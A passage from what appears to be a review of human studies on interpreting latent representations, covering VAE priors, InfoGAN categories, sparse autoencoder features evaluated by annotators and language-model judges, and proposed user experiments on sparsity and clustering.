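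A separate control for categories therefore seems to help people a lot. But these categories came from labels, whereas a model with a mixture prior must learn them from the data and may group the digits differently. InfoGAN, a generator trained against a second network that detects fake images, learned its categories without labels. It separated them imperfectly, and people matched 51% of the targets with it. Some participants didn't realise they could use the buttons, so this score may partly reflect the interface.

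Eight of the ten people in the think-aloud study said at some point that the agreement score didn't match their own sense of how similar two images were. A VAE's reconstruction term has the same problem.

### Human studies from 2025 and 2026

A user study described in *LatentGandr* (2026) supports the finding about mixed dimensions. It tested two interfaces for exploring the latent space of an image generator. In both, participants found it somewhat unclear what the sliders controlled, and several found them harder to interpret when one slider changed several features at once. Some suggested choosing a starting point from a scatter plot and refining it with sliders. That would fit the idea that different structures serve different purposes, since a scatter plot relies on similar images being close together and a slider relies on each dimension having a clear effect.

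Most of the other recent studies concern sparse autoencoders or single neurons and use people mainly to check an automated method. For *C²R* (2026), three annotators predicted when 30 sparse autoencoder features would be active, making 450 predictions each. Their answers matched a language model's 97.3% of the time, which the paper takes as support for using the language model as a judge. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated the plausibility of interpretations of 40 features without seeing the automated scores. With 4 out of 5 as the pass mark, one researcher agreed with the automated system on 38 features and the other on 37.

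These results suggest that automated scores can stand in for human ratings of the same kind. They don't show that sparse features are easier to understand than other representations. Plausibility is also a weak standard for Lipton, who warned that explanations can be both plausible and misleading. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) comes closer to testing correctness, using crowdsourced ratings to estimate how well a description of a neuron correlates with the neuron's activity. But this tests the description, and a good description of one neuron provides little evidence about the structure of the whole representation.

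Other studies are further from testing structure. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested the usability of a tool for examining a text classifier through its sparse features, with five doctoral students who already knew about sparse autoencoders. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compare features with concepts that people have labelled in images. They also use pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute to check whether the matching feature responds. Very large sets of features could do worse on this check than moderately sized ones. The method needs no user study, so it can show that a feature matches a human concept but not that a person could work out the concept from the feature.

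### Structures that nobody has tested on people

No published study seems to have compared how well people understand a VAE with a Gaussian prior and the same VAE with a clustered prior, a hierarchical prior, a prior with independent groups of dimensions, or the sparse prior that Mathieu and colleagues used. Overlap between encodings is one of decomposition's two conditions, but no one seems to have varied it while holding the rest of a model fixed.

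The support for sparsity is the most indirect. Klindt and colleagues cite a study of sparse word codes in which people became better at spotting an unrelated word, a task much like the intruder test for topics. Ross and colleagues suggest that people might cope with a 100-dimensional representation if they only had to consider a few dimensions at a time, but they didn't test this.

Their slider task would need some changes to do so. With 50 sliders, a person would first have to find the ten or so that matter for a given image, and the search could hide any benefit of sparsity. Showing only the active sliders would remove the search, but an ordinary VAE would need a similar shortlist for a fair comparison. Clusters would need a different task, such as looking at a few members of each cluster and then deciding where a new image belongs. A biologist sorting cells would face much the same task,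 so the result would also show whether the clusters are useful in practice.
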